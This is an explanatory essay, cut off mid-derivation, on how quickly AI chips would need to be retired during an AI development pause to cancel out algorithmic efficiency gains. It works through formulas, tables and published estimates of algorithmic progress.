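# How fast AI chips must be retired during a pause to offset better algorithms

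## What retiring chips during a pause is meant to do

Chip retirement is the deliberate and permanent removal of AI processors from use. During a pause in AI development, it is meant to offset better algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer calculations, and each improvement makes existing chips more useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the historical rate to be about threefold a year. If that rate held through a pause and the number of chips stayed the same, the chips could do the work of three times as many after one year, nine times as many after two, and 27 times as many after three. These multiples are calculated from an assumed rate and are not a published finding,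 and estimates of the rate differ widely.

Retiring chips about as fast as algorithms improve would offset the improvement. The pauses under discussion are long enough for this to matter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on the most capable AI systems that would last until the field could justify going on. Barnett and Scher think this might take decades. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a fixed stock of chips would become about 59,000 times (3¹⁰) as useful in ten years. Nobody knows whether the rate would last that long, especially during a pause.

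### Chips, training runs and effective compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Developers use large numbers of these chips for research, training and serving customers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. In a training run, the chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.3. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

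Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of deliveries, converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses chips' specifications, and their actual performance can differ.

The installed base is all usable AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total deliveries at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and deliveries have grown quickly since. Total deliveries differ slightly from the installed base because some delivered chips are still waiting to be installed and others have been retired. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because it considers most of the stock too new for this to make much difference.

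Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets from a given number of FLOP. Training costs fall when it improves, but also when chips get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that drop came from cheaper chips. When the stock of chips is fixed, their price no longer determines how much computing is available, so only the part due to better algorithms matters. Research cited in the paper found that better algorithms halved the FLOP needed for image classification every nine months between 2012 and 2022, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year.

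The comparison is rougher for language models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, on more powerful chips. Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek's strong performance with so little computing to improvements in the model's design and in the number formats used to train it.

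The algorithmic progress factor, *g*, is how many times less compute a given capability needs after one year of such gains. Despite its name, it also includes gains from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of yearly model recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4's training, so the split at the frontier may differ. If it is similar, most of the gains would continue during a pause that stopped work on model design but not on data.

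Effective compute joins the two quantities. It is physical compute multiplied by the accumulated gains in efficiency:

effective compute after *t* years = physical compute after *t* years × *g*ᵗ

If *g* is 3, a million H100-equivalents can do after one year what 3 million could do at the start, and after two years what 9 million could. *g* can't be measured directly from the hardware in a data centre, because it depends on what counts as "the same capability". One common measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a *g* based on loss would not reflect progress in that stage.

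### Overhang

Overhang is capability that developers could reach quickly once a pause ends or breaks down, because chips or algorithms have accumulated in the meantime. The term originally had a narrower meaning, described in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*: a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. In debates about pausing, the usual example is a temporary ban. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, during which hardware keeps improving. When the ban lifts, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and capabilities jump towards where they would have been without the ban. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes for overhang*, suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) of training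 compute.

Overhang has two sources, chips and unused algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* finds both in a proposal by the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast, so Forethought reckons that if the pause broke down in 2033, the resulting explosion would be 25 times as fast. Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would publish their new methods and a consortium would forbid the dangerous ones. Anyone who broke the deal could then use all the forbidden methods almost at once.

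A ban on large training runs does not stop the chip supply from growing or algorithms from improving. It caps the FLOP in a single run but does not limit how many chips factories may deliver. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A ban would presumably reduce demand for chips, but customers would still want them to run existing models. Researchers could also test many ideas in runs far below the ceiling. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it restricts research as well because they expect models trained at that ceiling to keep getting better. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking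 compliance.

The two sources also affect each other. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) stresses that researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Removing chips may therefore slow algorithmic progress too, provided that the chips used for experiments are among those removed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of chips used for such experiments, which could slow algorithmic progress in the same way without removing any chips.

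Not everyone expects overhang to matter much. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for a pause imposed from outside followed by rapid catch-up, and found one near match. The land speed record did not improve significantly between 1939 and 1963, when cars began to use jet engines that aircraft makers had developed in the meantime. AI Impacts suggests that such cases are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talent move elsewhere, and suppliers improve an input more slowly when a major customer stops growing.

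These are good reasons to doubt that a leap would follow an orderly end to a pause, but they are weaker if the pause breaks down. A government that cheats does not have to wait for a legislature to repeal any law, and slower progress in new chips does not affect the chips already in its data centres.

### Three aims for a limit on chips

"Limiting chips" can mean holding physical compute flat, holding effective compute flat, or only slowing the growth of overhang. These policies seem similar but lead to very different results.

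Governments can hold physical compute flat by allowing new chips only as replacements for old ones. Inspectors can check this by counting chips, but algorithms keep improving, so the whole 27-fold gain in the opening example remains. To hold effective compute flat, governments must also shrink the stock each year by the same factor that algorithms improve. If they aim only to slow the growth of overhang, they remove as many chips as they can and accept that effective compute still rises.

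The table works through the three aims for a stock of 100 units, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year and there are no other additions. The figures are illustrative, and the last row's rate of removing half the stock each year is arbitrary.

| Aim | Chips left after three years | Effective compute after three years | Overhang added, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold physical compute flat | 100 | 2,700 | 1.4 |
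| Hold effective compute flat | 3.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Slow the growth of overhang, by removing half the stock each year | 12.5 | about 340 | 0.5 |

Retiring chips fast enough to offset better algorithms is meant to hold effective compute flat. This is a demanding aim, and the idea should be tested against it. If the necessary rate proves out of reach, retiring chips more slowly would still be useful because it would slow the growth of overhang. Retiring half the stock each year, for example, would mean that effective compute took about eight years to grow 27-fold instead of three.

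With fewer chips, anyone who abandons the pause also starts more slowly. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that keeps existing chips under monitoring, but they grant that decommissioning them along with the chip supply chain might stretch the time a country needs to build the infrastructure to a decade or more. That estimate depends on including the supply chain, because a defector could order replacements if the factories were intact. Timing also matters because, Forethought warns, people will be very reluctant to destroy such valuable data centres once they are built.

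The table treats the stock as a single total, but a training run uses only part of it. The danger is most closely tied to frontier-relevant compute, meaning the effective compute that someone could gather for one leading training run within a set time. This falls in proportion to the installed base only if the removals include chips in the large clusters.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better algorithms, an access effect and a performance effect. They adapt this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that the same investment yields higher performance over time, so all actors, including those at the frontier, can build better models.

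Their example has three actors with fixed budgets: a large investor, a middling company and an individual. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with some "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the large investor can do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual can, the large investor has models well beyond X. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first among those with the most compute and then spread to others.

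Retirement targets the performance effect. Chips in large clusters are the easiest to find and count, and removing them lowers the highest capability that anyone can train. Retirement does much less to limit access, because small holdings are easy to miss. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, by Scher and colleagues' figures. If algorithms improved threefold a year, an owner who kept them hidden for three years would have the equivalent of 432 H100s. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

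Retiring chips could even help smaller actors catch up faster. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a ceiling on performance holds back the leaders while the access effect continues, so smaller actors close the gap. A retirement policy that reached only the large owners would deliberately impose such a ceiling. If a leader had a thousand times the compute of a hidden rival, and its performance were held flat while the rival's algorithms improved threefold a year, it would lose its whole advantage in a little over six years. This would weaken defence, because Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to use their better models to protect everyone else, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

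Catching up might take longer than this, because some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but might improve it fourfold at 10²⁵. A hidden rival with few chips would then get less than the full yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Removing the large clusters would also prevent developers from using the gains that depend on them, so retiring the same number of chips would reduce capability more than the simple formula for effective compute implies.

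## How to calculate the required retirement rate

To hold effective compute flat, governments must remove enough chips each year to cancel that year's gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the installed base at the start of a year is *S*. Better algorithms make each chip *g* times as useful by the end of the year. If governments retire a share *r* of the stock and no new chips arrive, effective compute at the end of the year is

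*S* × (1 − *r*) × *g*

This equals the original *S* only if (1 − *r*) × *g* = 1. The stock must therefore shrink to 1/*g* of its size each year, and the required retirement rate is

*r* = 1 − 1/*g*

If *g* is 3, governments must retire two thirds of the chips each year. A stock of 900,000 H100-equivalents would fall to 300,000 after one year and 100,000 after two, but with better algorithms the remaining chips could still do the work of the original 900,000. The percentage of chips retired is smaller than the percentage gain it offsets. A threefold improvement is a 200% gain and requires retiring 67% of the stock, while a 10% gain requires retiring 9%.

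Scher and Thiergart use the same division to show how small a data centre inspectors might have to monitor. If training a model took 10,000 H100s in 2022 and algorithms improved threefold a year, it would take about 1,100 in 2024. An owner of 10,000 H100s would have to retire about 8,900 of them over those two years to be no better able to train that model than at the start.

The formula treats chips and algorithms as interchangeable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that this requires algorithmic progress to be scale-free, meaning that it saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. If some gains appear only in large runs, as in Davidson's example, the formula overestimates how many chips must be removed. Suppose a government measured a tenfold gain on its largest clusters and removed 90% of its chips. If the gain on the remaining chips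 was only fivefold, effective compute would fall by half.

### Removing chips continuously

Algorithms improve throughout the year, so effective compute grows more when removals are further apart. If *g* is 3 and governments remove chips only on 31 December, effective compute nearly triples before it drops back. If they remove 24% of the remaining stock each quarter, it rises by up to 32% between removals. Removing about 9% each month keeps the rise below 10%.

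If governments remove chips continuously, the stock after *t* years is

*S* × *e*^(−*t* ln *g*)

where *e* is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The removal rate is ln *g* per year. For *g* = 3 this is 1.1, or 110% a year, which sounds impossible. But the rate applies to a stock that is always shrinking. It amounts to removing about 0.3% of the remaining chips every day, and a third of the original stock is still there after a year.

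Some papers report algorithmic progress as a continuous rate, which readers must convert to *g* before using the simple formula. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses a rate of 0.541 a year, derived from a 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years. This corresponds to a *g* of about 1.7 and a retirement rate of 42%, not 54%.

Governments must remove half of the stock every ln 2 / ln *g* years. This half-life equals the time better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of that halving time for language models: 8, 6 and 7½ months. Any of them can be used directly as the half-life for a retirement schedule.

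### How the rate depends on algorithmic progress

The table applies these formulas to a range of values for *g*, assuming no new production. Its figures are calculations, not published findings.

| Algorithmic progress factor (*g*) | Share retired in year one | Share left after three years | Half-life of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 75% | 7.3 years |
| 1.3 | 23% | 46% | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 1 year |
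| 3 | 67% | 3.7% | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 83% | 0.46% | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 3.6 months |
| 16 | 94% | 0.024% | 3 months |
| 60 | 98% | 0.0005% | 2 months |

The lower rows differ more than the share retired in year one suggests. Retiring 90% of chips leaves six times as many as retiring 98.3%. After three years, the difference is 216-fold. A stock of a million H100-equivalents would shrink to 1,000 if *g* were 10, and to about five if it were 60.

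Published estimates of *g* cover most of the table. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range from threefold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and gives estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes this method as quite unreliable. Governments would have to choose a retirement rate without knowing which figure is right. If they planned for threefold progress and the true figure was sixfold, effective compute would double every year. If the true figure was tenfold, effective compute would reach 37 times its starting level after three years, even if governments carried out every planned removal. If they instead planned for tenfold progress by retiring 90% a year, and the true figure was threefold, effective compute would fall by 70% in the first year.

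### New production

So far the calculation has assumed that no new chips arrive. Let *p* be the computing power of the chips added during a year, as a share of the stock at the start of that year. The stock at the end of the year is then *S* × (1 − *r* + *p*). Setting this equal to *S*/*g* gives

*r* = 1 + *p* − 1/*g*

If *g* is 3 and new chips add 10% to the stock, the required retirement rate rises from 67% to 77%. A flat target becomes impossible to meet once *p* exceeds 1/*g*, because the new chips alone then provide more computing power than the target allows, even if governments retire every older chip.

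Current production is far above this limit. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which puts *p* at about 1.6 if few chips were retired. For every 100 units of computing power at the start of the year, factories added about 160. If *g* is 3, the target for the end of the year is 33 units. Scrapping all 100 original units would still leave the 160 new ones, almost five times the target.

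Production would therefore have to fall by 79% for a flat target to be possible, and even then every older chip would have to be retired. If *g* is 10, the required cut is 94%. If progress is slower and *g* is 1.3, the required cut is about half. Governments could also let factories keep running and destroy the new chips on delivery, but this would have the same effect as closing the factories and would cost much more.

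Even a small, steady flow of new chips eventually exceeds the total stock allowed, because that total shrinks every year. Suppose *g* is 3, the stock is 100 units and factories deliver 10 units a year. In the first year, governments retire 77 of the original units and finish with 33. In the second year, they retire 32 of those 33 and finish with 11. The target for the third year is 3.7 units, which is less than the 10 that factories deliver. Governments would therefore have to cut permitted production threefold each year as well.

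This is a severe condition, but production is probably easier to control than the existing stock. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They consider a complete halt to production feasible because there are so few factories and suppliers. Barnett also expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

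### What partial retirement achieves

Governments may be unable or unwilling to retire chips at the full rate. In that case effective compute still grows, and each year it is multiplied by

*g* × (1 + *p* − *r*)

At present rates of production, with a *g* of 3 and no retirement, this comes to 7.8-fold a year. Stopping production would reduce it to threefold, without requiring governments to find or destroy any chip already in use. Retiring 62% of a fixed stock every year would have the same proportional effect.

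Once production has stopped, the multiple is *g* × (1 − *r*), and effective compute takes ln 10 / ln(*g* × (1 − *r*)) years to rise tenfold. The next table gives this time, calculated for three values of *g*.

| Share of the stock retired each year | Years to a tenfold rise, *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
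| 50% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 12.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 67% (two thirds) | never | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Retiring few chips achieves little. If *g* is 3, retiring 10% of chips each year delays the tenfold rise by less than three months, from 2.1 to 2.3 years. Retiring 50% delays it to 5.7 years. Going from 50% to 60% adds another seven years, because effective compute is already growing slowly at 50% and retiring more chips removes a large part of the remaining growth.

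These long delays depend on *g* being low. If it is 6, the same step from 50% to 60% adds only about six months. A government that retired half its chips expecting to gain almost six years might gain only two, or less than 18 months if *g* were 10. The table also keeps *g* constant, but the delays would be longer if removing chips slowed research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress.

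### Why the target needs a fixed time window

The formulas count chips, but training also takes time:

FLOP in a training run = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A developer that loses half its cluster can still train the same model by running the remaining chips for twice as long, since the total work is the same.

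Scher and colleagues rely on long training times as a safeguard. Their treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, such a cluster would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which their treaty requires approval, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight H100s would take four years to reach the ceiling. Better algorithms shorten the time needed to train a given model. If they cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, a model that took two years to train on 16 H100s at the start would take eight months with the methods available a year later, and 27 days with those available after three years.

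Longer training runs can offset the effect of retiring chips in the same way. Suppose *g* is 3 and governments retire two thirds of the chips in a year, as the formula requires. If the leading developer then trains for nine months instead of three and keeps the same chips throughout, its run will have about three times the effective compute of the previous year's, and the target will be missed.

"Flat" therefore has to mean flat within a fixed period, such as the effective compute available for one run of at most six months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* similarly assumes a maximum of three months, and finds that runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP can't then be done efficiently because moving data between chips takes too long. The length of the period doesn't affect the retirement rate *r*, as long as it doesn't grow over time. Six months allows twice as much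 computing as three, both at the start and in every later year, so *r* is the same for both.

Utilisation can also rise, but only to 100%. Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example for training, and going from there to perfect utilisation would make the same chips 2.5 times as productive. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, and some of these innovations let developers use their hardware more effectively without reducing the number of calculations. A value of *g* measured only in FLOP would not include these gains.

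### How far developers could stretch a run

Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

Sevilla and colleagues derive this limit from a simple model in which a developer with a deadline chooses when to start training. Starting later gives access to better technology but leaves less time to train. If the technology improves at a continuous rate *k* and the developer can't upgrade during the run, the best run length is 1/*k* years. Epoch AI gets its figure of about nine months by combining threefold yearly algorithmic progress with a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in the computing power that a dollar buys.

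During a pause with no new chips, only better algorithms would give developers a reason to delay starting a training run. With a fixed stock of chips, the model gives a best run length of 11 months if *g* is 3 and 3.8 years if *g* is 1.3. Slower algorithmic progress lowers the required retirement rate but makes long runs more attractive.

A shrinking stock limits what a developer can gain by waiting. If governments remove chips continuously at the full rate, the total computation the stock can ever do equals what the full original stock could do in 1/ln *g* years, or 11 months for *g* = 3. A run that used every chip from the start of the pause and never ended would have only about four times the effective compute of a three-month run. A run that began later would have better algorithms but fewer chips, and the two effects would cancel.

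This limit holds only if developers keep the methods they started the run with. Sevilla and colleagues consider that a reasonable approximation, since the training recipe may be more or less fixed once a run begins. If developers could adopt each improvement as it appeared, every extra month would add as much effective compute as the first.

Counting chips does not show how long a run has lasted, so a fixed time window needs a separate rule. Barnett's 2025 paper distinguishes hardware caps, which limit operations per second, from FLOP caps, which limit total operations over a period (for example, 10²¹ FLOP a month). A FLOP cap of this kind has a time window built in, but enforcing it requires running the work in a central cloud or fitting chips with counters. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes both kinds of limit, with 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second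 for running one. Hardware working at the second limit would take about 116 days to reach the first. To keep capability flat as algorithms improve, a cap on total FLOP must also fall by the same factor *g* each year.

Governments that can't monitor running time could allow for longer runs by removing more chips at the start. If they feared developers would stretch runs from three months to a year, they could make a one-time further cut of 75% to the stock, then continue at the usual rate. With *g* at 3, this would bring the removal schedule forward by about 15 months.

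## Which estimate of algorithmic progress to use

Once production has stopped, the required retirement rate depends only on *g*, and published values of *g* range from below 2 to 60. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Some cover only pretraining, while others cover finished models. Some estimate how much better a model could get on a fixed amount of compute, while others estimate how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model. A government choosing a retirement rate needs an estimate based on the quantity it is trying to hold constant.

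### How researchers measure *g*

To estimate *g*, researchers need each model's release date, training compute, and ability score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the published estimates, describes two methods. In the simpler one, a researcher picks a level of ability, lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fits a line to their training compute over time. If the least compute needed to reach that level falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, *g* is 10.

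The other method fits an equation to many models at once. A basic version is

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with *g* = *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. A small error in *k* changes *g* a lot. If Δ*b* is 0.3, a *k* of 0.2 gives a *g* of 4.5, and a *k* of 0.12 gives 12.

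Both methods are short of data. Many leading companies don't publish their training compute, and outsiders' estimates can be wrong. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Benchmarks also become too easy within a year or two, so few of them are useful for comparing an old model with a new one.

### Threefold a year, from models of 2012 to 2023

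The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231 of them. They measured a model's ability by how well it predicts the next word in three standard collections of text.

The researchers started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of text it was trained on. They then added a term for time, which makes each parameter and page of text count for more every year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they were. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the error of models left out of the fit.

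They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which corresponds to a *g* of 2.8. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is wide, from about 2 to 22 months, or a *g* of 1.5 to 64. Their preferred version of the equation, taken alone, gave 6.1 months, or a *g* of 3.9. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold rate in their draft treaty, which is close to the 2.8 estimate.

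The study has several weaknesses as a guide to a pause. It covers only pretraining, and it ends before companies began training models to reason at length. Compounding its rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In reality some are ahead, and they may also have the most compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction. Epoch AI calls the criticism potentially devastating, because the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

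### Sixfold a year, from recent benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses newer models and a broader measure of ability. Its main analysis covers models from 2023 onwards. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place the models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

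Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data. Only three model families qualified, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. This gives *g* = *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which would require retiring 83% of chips a year.

Much of this result depends on 12 Llama models. Taken separately, the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families give *g* values of 5, 4 and 20. The researchers do not know why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much. With statistical error included, the estimates from the three families range from no progress to 50-fold progress a year.

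Other ways of analysing the same data give different answers. When the team estimated *k* from every model with known training compute, *g* was 2.7 for the most capable models and 3.5 for the most efficient ones. These figures are probably too low because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so this method counts some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute. A regression on both compute and release date gave a *g* of 20.

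The team's direct comparisons, which have a median of about tenfold, come from fitting lines to models that reached the same capability with successively less training compute, at ten levels of capability. Such comparisons can mislead. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month of ordinary progress, *g* would be 5¹², or about 240 million. OpenAI probably already had more efficient methods than xAI, the maker of Grok.

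The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The team estimates that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would still have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). Stopping the growth of training compute would therefore have removed a little less than half of the yearly progress.

### Catching up with models that already exist

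The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts this at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Its author, Aaron Scher, is also first author on the draft treaty that assumes threefold progress.

Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of a dozen or so levels of this index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute at the time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with more data was about 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute.

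One critic objected that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result. The critic argued that their makers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a great advance. Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded that the objection was wrong, but still thought the method too sensitive to choices that should hardly matter. The slope was twofold a year at one level of the index and 30,000-fold at another.

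The critic's two other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may do well on popular benchmarks because developers trained them with those benchmarks in mind. Newer models also reason for longer before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use, where the method doesn't count it. Scher is also cautious about the results. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 200-fold. His and the critic's predictions for the year to September 2026 were fairly close. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Both thought a threefold rate was too low for catch-up.

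Catch-up can be this fast because later developers can learn from the model they are trying to match. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so this looks like an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But distillation requires a stronger model to exist already. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce its abilities, but it doesn't let anyone train a better model with another 10²⁵ FLOP. A *g* of 20 or 60 therefore overstates how fast the best possible model would improve during a pause.

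### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All the estimates so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measuring how much compute each innovation saved.

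Most innovations, such as better ways to encode the order of words, each reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together they saved less than the product of their separate savings. In small runs, all the innovations the team tested reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for several innovations they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold.

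Two innovations saved proportionally more compute as training runs grew. One was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word after another. In the team's experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. The other was a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little text, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022. The correction makes little difference in small runs but more in large ones.

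Extrapolating to the size of leading runs in 2023, the team estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer contributes 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, which together account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Other innovations contribute the rest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, the total gain over the same 11 years might be only 20-fold, which is a *g* of about 1.3.

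If this is right, part of what looked like a steady stream of new algorithms came from developers using the same few in ever larger training runs. The team shows how misleading this can be with a series of Transformers that get larger each year but never change in design. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers.

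The team extrapolates a very long way, from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of 10²² FLOP. With the projection tied to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold if the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's rates of improvement were 25% larger or smaller. Other assumptions widen the range further. The experiments also left out new data, reinforcement learning and anything invented after 2023.

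The study may also understate how much of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale. It puts the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, at a constant twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with the size of the training run.

### How smaller runs change the retirement rate

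Retiring chips would eventually make the largest runs smaller. If algorithms save less in smaller runs, the simple formula overestimates the required retirement rate.

Suppose better algorithms multiply efficiency by *g* in a run of today's size, *C*₀. In a run of size *C*, the gain is *g* × (*C*/*C*₀)ˢ, where *s* is a scale exponent. If *s* is 0, the gain is the same in every run. If *s* is 0.3, a run a tenth of the size gets half the gain. The effective compute of the new run, relative to today's, is

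(*C*/*C*₀) × *g* × (*C*/*C*₀)ˢ = *g* × (*C*/*C*₀)^(1 + *s*)

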